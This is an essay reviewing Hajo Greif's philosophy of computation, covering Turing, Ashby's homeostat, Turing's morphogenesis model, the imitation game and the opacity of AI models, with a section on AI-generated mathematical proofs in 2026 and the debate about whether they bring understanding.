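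Greif likes the account because it lets brains and electronic devices both count as computing without working like a clerk with a pencil. It also lets him compare how they work inside without requiring them to be the same type of thing. But a wider definition of computing does not by itself enlarge the set of problems any machine can solve. Realistic models of neural networks may resemble brains much more than clerks do, but Greif notes that at the basic level they still run on Turing's principles. He also accepts that some important parts of human thought may not be computation even in the wider sense.

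### AI's proofs of 2026

Greif concludes that how human and machine abilities compare is a matter for empirical investigation and future human invention. He wrote in 2020, so the application of his distinctions to the mathematics AI produced in 2026 is not his.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves focus very sharply only for a short time, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than in the worst case. Human mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*. The models proved the conjecture in every dimension using a new auxiliary differential equation, and a day later the proof was in Lean,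 a proof-checking language.

Greif uses "invention" for the human making of new mathematical principles, concepts or objects. The auxiliary equation seems to qualify, except that no human made it. The models run on digital computers, so apart from any random choices their work is Turing-computable. The equation is therefore strong evidence against the quick argument that machines cannot invent because they only follow rules. It also counts against Dreyfus, at least if research mathematics needs the kind of intuition he thought computers lacked. A machine doesn't need special training in mathematics to get this far, either. OpenAI had earlier used a general-purpose model to solve the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

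But Turing's theorems never ruled out such proofs, since a machine with unlimited time could find them by exhaustive search. In 2026, machines became faster at finding them. On 1 September, OpenAI began work on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, and by 8 September Axios had reported the solution in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). About 10,000 agents had worked on it, at a cost of millions of dollars. A single computer could in principle have done the same work by running the agents in turn, though far more slowly.

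OpenAI's models also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about how long it must take to decide whether a logical formula can be made true. The disproof changes what people believe about the speed of computation, but a Turing machine could always decide whether a formula can be made true by checking its truth table.

So the results do not refute any of the four hypotheses, which concern what is possible in principle, but they weaken the case that a machine needs an oracle to invent mathematics. This makes it look more likely than it did in 2020 that mathematical invention is itself Turing-computable, a possibility Greif passes over.

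The proofs may not bring understanding. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that solving is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They say mathematicians usually spend years discussing and simplifying a solution until students can learn it from a textbook. OpenAI partly agrees, and calls its manuscripts "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

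The medallists worry about whether people will understand, while Searle asked whether the machine does. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen gives an example from his own field. He complains that an OpenAI paper dwells on routine preliminaries and then introduces the crucial step as if it were obvious. He writes that there is a Lean proof, but "that doesn't give me any understanding".

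People can also gain understanding without solving anything. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he noticed a pattern in the differences between successive powers. The differences between the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, which always go up by 6, or 3 × 2 × 1. He found that a similar pattern holds for every higher power.

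Extensional equivalence therefore depends on how one describes the task. If a mathematician's task is to turn a problem into a correct proof, OpenAI's models can now do it for some of the hardest problems. If the task includes giving other people ideas they can use, a Lean file is only part of the job. But a machine might write a clear textbook, and one can also judge that by reading it. The medallists' distinction is a reason to expect more of the machine's output, not to require again that the machine work as people do.

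Human and machine mathematics also can't be cleanly separated by how well people understand them, as Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Humans proved the classification of finite simple groups, but the proof takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to work through AI's proofs as they have with this one.

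Some ideas may still occur only to people. In *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician Vincent Runge supposes that AI will not find some unexpected definitions and viewpoints by itself, but that once people supply such an idea, AI can absorb it and explore further. Such a gap would be a limit on a particular system at a particular time, whereas anti-computationalists need a limit that holds for every computer.

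## Turing between artificial intelligence and cybernetics

Histories of AI often contrast Turing with Ashby. They present Turing as the founder of symbolic AI, which tries to produce intelligence by having computers manipulate symbols according to rules, and Ashby as the representative of cybernetics and its self-regulating systems. In *Turing, Ashby, and "the Action of the Brain"*, the summary of his research project on the two men, Greif calls this split "intellectually sterile". He points out that neither of them showed much interest in how people represent the world in symbols, a central topic of symbolic AI.

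Turing and Ashby also knew each other. Both belonged to the Ratio Club, where British researchers met from 1949 to 1958 to discuss cybernetics, and they had corresponded before that. Greif (2018), in *The Action of the Brain*, quotes a letter Turing wrote to Ashby on about 19 November 1946, while designing the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), an early digital computer. Turing said he was more interested in "producing models of the action of the brain" than in the practical uses of computing. He hoped the ACE would try out different ways of behaving and keep or reject them, as Ashby had proposed. It could do so because a universal machine can imitate any other, but Ashby still built a special machine.

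### How the homeostat works

Ashby finished this machine, the homeostat, in 1948. It had four connected units, each with a magnetic needle that could swing away from a central position. The position of each needle controlled the current that its unit sent to the others, so a movement in one unit affected them all. Some of the units could stand for an organism and the rest for its environment. The machine worked like this:

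1. Someone pushes a needle away from the centre, or changes the environment in some other way.
2. The other units react. If their currents push the needle back, this is negative feedback, and the machine settles down.
3. If the currents push the needle further out, it eventually passes a fixed limit.
4. A switch then changes the unit's connections at random.
5. If the needle still doesn't settle, the switch tries again. Once the machine is stable, the switch stops and the connections stay as they are.

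In a simplified version with a single number, a needle is 4 units from the centre and the feedback multiplies this distance by 1.5 at each step, giving 6, 9 and 13.5. If the limit is 10, the needle has now passed it, so the switch picks another multiplier at random. A multiplier of 2 moves the needle even further out, and the switch has to pick again. A multiplier of one half brings the needle back towards the centre, so the machine keeps it, although nobody specified in advance which multipliers work.

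Ashby saw this as the same kind of process as Darwinian evolution. The random changes correspond to variation, the environment selects among them, and stability corresponds to fitness. The analogy is loose, because natural selection acts on populations whose members reproduce at different rates, whereas the homeostat is a single machine that replaces its own settings. Ashby also noted that organisms can usually add new adaptations without losing old ones. The homeostat can't do this reliably, since a reset wipes out settings that had worked.

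Greif sees two main differences between Ashby and Turing. Ashby's models were physical, and changes in the model had to correspond to changes in the thing modelled, while Turing looked for a formal description that a machine could work through. Ashby also made the environment part of his model, while Turing mostly treated the brain as a self-contained system with inputs and outputs. The first difference is real, although the example with multipliers shows that a computer can make similar adjustments without needles. The second seems more a matter of emphasis, because Turing also designed machines that could be reshaped by their surroundings.

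### Turing's unorganised machines

In his 1948 report, Turing described networks of simple units with random connections, which he called unorganised machines. As Stacewicz and colleagues explain, each unit has two inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. The output is 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise it is 1. Logicians call this operation NAND, short for "not and", and one can build any logical circuit from enough NAND units.

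In one version, every connection contains a small circuit that outside signals can switch on or off. A connection that is off always delivers a 1. The unit that receives it then reverses its other input, so the connection that is off makes no difference. A teacher can therefore change what the network does without rewiring it. Turing thought that training could turn a large enough network into a universal machine with limited memory.

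Turing called such a network "the simplest model of a nervous system" with randomly arranged neurons. It anticipated the artificial neural networks behind most of today's AI, so counting Turing only as a founder of the symbolic approach is misleading. His process of starting at random and keeping what works also resembles Ashby's. The main difference is that Turing worked out his networks on paper, as logic, and needed no particular hardware for them.

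### Growth without natural selection

Greif thinks that Turing's and Ashby's views of biology explain much of the difference between them. Ashby relied on Darwin. Turing's most detailed biological work, *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (1952), follows the Scottish biologist D'Arcy Thompson, who argued in *On Growth and Form* (1917) that physical and mathematical laws produce the shapes of organisms. According to Thompson, natural selection only removes the unfit.

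Morphogenesis is the development of an organism's form. An embryo starts as a group of nearly identical cells, and Turing wanted to know how it acquires a pattern. He imagined two chemicals, which he called morphogens, that react inside each cell and leak into neighbouring cells. Greif, Kubiak and Stacewicz (2023), in *Turing's Biological Philosophy*, give his simplified example, in which u and v are the amounts of the two chemicals. The cell makes the first chemical at the rate 5u − 6v + 1 and the second at the rate 6u − 7v + 1, so the first promotes the production of both and the second inhibits it. If u and v are both 1, both rates are 0 and the amounts stay constant. In a sealed cell, any small disturbance to this balance dies away.

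Now put two of these cells side by side. Suppose that u leaks from the fuller cell into the emptier one at 0.5 times the difference between them, and v at 4.5 times the difference. By chance, cell 1 starts with slightly more of both:

| Chemical | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Rate of production in cell 1 | Rate of leakage to cell 2 | Net gain in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
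| v | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Cell 1 has a surplus of 0.06 in u, growing at a rate of 0.12, and a surplus of 0.02 in v, growing at a rate of 0.04. Each surplus grows at a rate of twice its size, so the growth accelerates, while cell 2 falls behind at the same pace. This happens because v, which holds u back, diffuses out of cell 1 much more easily than u does, so diffusion, which normally evens out differences, creates one here.

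Turing worked out the result for a ring of 20 cells, where the chemicals can settle into evenly spaced peaks. He suggested that such peaks determine where Hydra, a small freshwater animal, grows its tentacles. Biologists have since found evidence for similar mechanisms in the markings of angelfish and the development of digits.

None of this involves natural selection. Greif's example is the sunflower, whose florets form patterns based on the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before it). He thinks florets in a grid would probably serve the plant just as well, so selection doesn't explain the pattern. The laws of growth may make a grid impossible.

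*Turing's Biological Philosophy* suggests several reasons why Turing preferred Thompson to Darwin. Turing had been interested in growth and chemistry since childhood. He had noticed that unrelated plants can have similar patterns, which shared genes could hardly explain. He also told his student Robin Gandy that he wanted to "defeat the argument from design", which required an explanation that used only physics and chemistry.

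Another reason the paper gives is that evolutionary theory was not yet precise enough for Turing's kind of mathematics. This is less convincing, because Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright had worked out much of the mathematics of natural selection by the early 1930s. A simpler explanation is that Turing was asking a different question. Selection can explain why striped fish leave more offspring than plain ones, but not how skin cells produce stripes. The two theories are also compatible, since genes could affect how easily the chemicals spread, and selection could favour some of those genes.

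Turing also used Darwinian ideas when he wrote about learning. In 1950 he proposed building a machine like a child's mind and then teaching it. He compared the machine's initial structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. So the contrast with Ashby holds for Turing's work on growth but not for his work on learning. Greif, Kubiak and Stacewicz (2024), in *Selection, growth and form*, call Turing's two theories "an unequal couple". In their view, both point towards thinking as biological and dependent on a body, but Turing's method could not directly treat it as such.

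Turing hoped to connect the two. In February 1951, he wrote to the zoologist J. Z. Young that the brain must have a structure that an embryo can grow, and that his own theory might clarify which structures this rules out. He died before he could work this out.

### A universal method and the brain

Turing applied mathematical and computational methods to calculation, learning and the growth of plants. Greif concludes that Turing was right to claim that computation is a universal method of modelling, but that this does not make the brain a computer. Greif writes that anyone who wants to argue that thinking literally is computation "will have to look somewhere else than Turing".

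Turing's equations for morphogenesis, for example, describe chemicals whose amounts change continuously, and a digital computer approximates these changes in small steps. A good approximation shows how a plant may grow, but it is not evidence that the plant does arithmetic.

Turing made a similar point about the brain in 1950. He wrote that the nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine, meaning one that jumps from one definite state to another, but argued that a digital computer could still imitate a continuous machine. His example was a differential analyser, a machine that solves equations with continuously moving parts and is never perfectly accurate. Asked for π, it might give any of several values close to 3.14. A digital computer could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities. An interrogator would then have trouble telling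 the two machines apart, because their answers would be similar even though they reached them in different ways.

There is some evidence on the other side. In 1948, Turing wrote that brains very nearly belong to the class of discrete machines, and he described them as machinery. Stacewicz and colleagues think he meant this only metaphorically, but that seems doubtful, since someone who says the brain nearly fits a technical definition is probably speaking literally. Greif makes the narrower and more easily defended claim that Turing's arguments require only that a computer can imitate the brain's behaviour closely enough, whatever Turing believed about the brain itself.

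*Turing's Biological Philosophy* goes further and suggests that Turing was willing to accept parts of life and mind that no mechanism explains. The evidence for this is weak, and the paper calls it too scattered for firm conclusions. The evidence includes an essay about spirit that Turing probably wrote in 1932, when he was about 20, and his remark in 1950 that the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming". The remark shows that he took telepathy seriously, but he built no theory of the mind on it. The paper also mentions that Turing left the random disturbance that sets off pattern formation outside his model. But he suggested ordinary physical causes for it, such as Brownian motion, the random movement of small particles in a fluid.

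### What the imitation game was for

In the imitation game, from Turing's 1950 paper, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Müller and Ayesh (2012), in *Revisiting Turing and His Test*, give the usual reading, that a machine counts as thinking if the interrogator cannot reliably identify it after five minutes. Greif's paper in the same volume, *Laws of Form and the Force of Function*, argues that the game was a demonstration of how much the computational method could do, and that Turing did not intend it as a definition or a real test of intelligence.

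He compares the imitation game with a flight simulator, which shows pilots how a plane responds to the controls but does not need wings. A simulation that researchers use to explain something also needs a theory of how the original works, and its relevant parts must correspond to parts of the original. The imitation game comes with no theory of what goes on in people when they talk, so a machine's success would not reveal how people do it.

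Greif also uses biology's distinction between homology and analogy. A bat's wing and a human hand are homologous because both developed from the same limb in a common ancestor, although they have different uses. An eye and a robot's camera are analogous because both are used to navigate, although they have no common origin. Greif thinks that critics who would reject even a perfect imitation are demanding homology, which no computer can have. Analogy is possible, but a convincing conversation is not enough to establish it. One would also have to know what conversation does for people and whether it does the same for the machine. Greif therefore suggests studying how people and machines interact in a shared environment.

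He is right that Turing was not offering a definition. In a radio discussion in 1952, Turing said that he did not want to define thinking. But in the same discussion he called the game a test, and he wanted a jury of people who were not experts on machines. In 1950 he had also given the kind of detail one gives for a test, predicting that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. And no machine at the time could play the game well, so the game could not yet demonstrate what computers can do.

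It makes more sense to call the game a thought experiment, as Gonçalves (2020) does in *Machines will think*. Gonçalves traces it to Turing's disputes with the physicist Douglas Hartree, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In 1949, Jefferson said that no machine would equal the brain until it could write a sonnet from thoughts and emotions it felt. In his 1950 paper, Turing replied by imagining an examiner who asks a machine about the wording of its sonnet and gets sensible answers. He thought most people would then accept the machine as more than a parrot.

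Miłkowski (2022), in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, argues that Turing designed the imitation game as a thought experiment to change the reader's idea of intelligence. Conceptual engineering means improving a concept instead of describing how people already use it. Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by taking an opinion poll on what the words mean. In the game, typed messages hide the machine's body, and a free choice of topics makes it hard to succeed with a narrow trick. Nobody has to play it, because a reader who can imagine a machine winning can already make sense of machine intelligence.

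But readers can imagine the same thing and draw opposite conclusions. Searle's Chinese room also gives perfect answers, and Searle concludes that it understands nothing. Turing seems to have expected such disagreements. He wrote in 1948 that whether people call something intelligent depends partly on their state of mind, and that they are less likely to call a machine intelligent once they have worked out the rules of its behaviour.

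### Why AI models are hard to understand

Even experts often cannot work out the rules that today's AI systems follow, so critics call these systems opaque. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif points out that this complaint can be about an algorithm or about the model that uses it, and that it can describe the system itself or what people know about it. In another paper from 2022, he uses the contrast between cybernetics and Turing's universal machine to explain one source of the opacity.

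Greif begins with analogue models, as the philosopher Max Black described them in 1962. Each relevant part of an analogue model corresponds to exactly one part of the original, and the parts are related in the same way. Examples include the homeostat and a machine built by the economist Bill Phillips, in which water flowing through tubes and valves represented money flowing through an economy. Users can see which part stands for what, and the model amounts to a hypothesis that the original works in the same way. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, Greif's *Exploring Minds* (2021) had already sorted AI models by whether their likeness to the mind is formal or material, and by whether they start from a theory.

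The correspondence is less clear in computer models, because a universal machine can run a model of almost anything. In a program that simulates Turing's two chemicals, for example, the numbers for u and v stand for amounts of chemical, but the order in which the program updates the cells may not stand for anything. Someone could understand every line of the program without knowing which parts represent something in the embryo.

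Greif's example is the Monte Carlo method, which solves problems by drawing random numbers. Physicists used it to study how nuclear bombs ignite. It can also be used to estimate the area of a circle, by scattering random points over a square around the circle and counting how many land inside the circle. The circle isn't random, so the randomness belongs to the method rather than to what is being modelled.

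A model can be opaque because its calculations are too long or complicated to follow, or because nobody has specified what its parts represent. Greif argues that attempts to explain AI by making its algorithms easier to follow help mainly with the complexity, and may not help people understand what they can learn about the world from the model.

Greif compares two present-day approaches that both use artificial neural networks. Deep neural networks have many layers of units, and their designers mostly want them to solve a task, such as recognising objects in pictures. The units need not correspond to anything in a brain. Predictive processing is a theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and passes on mainly the errors in its predictions. Its supporters claim that the calculations in their models correspond to calculations in the brain. Greif concludes that how transparent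 a model is depends primarily on what people built it for, not on its computational properties.

The distinction is useful, but a model that is easy to understand can still be wrong. An economy may not behave like the water in Phillips's hydraulic model, and Greif acknowledges that models of predictive processing still lacked independent verification.

He also seems to put too much weight on the designers' purpose. A network trained only to get answers right may still develop parts that correspond to something in the world. Researchers could look for such a part, change it, and check whether the output changes as expected. If it does, they have learned what the part represents, even though nobody planned it. Studying a network's insides can therefore help with both kinds of opacity. Greif himself mentions research that uses deep networks as partial models of human vision.

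His argument is also mainly about models in science. When a bank's program turns down a loan, the applicant wants to know why it did. The program is then the thing to explain, not a model of something else, so its inner workings matter directly.

Greif left open whether deep networks could add to human knowledge or whether science would have to change its methods or aims. Mathematics in 2026 suggests one way networks can add to knowledge without such a change, since people can check and study a proof even if they can't follow how the network found it.
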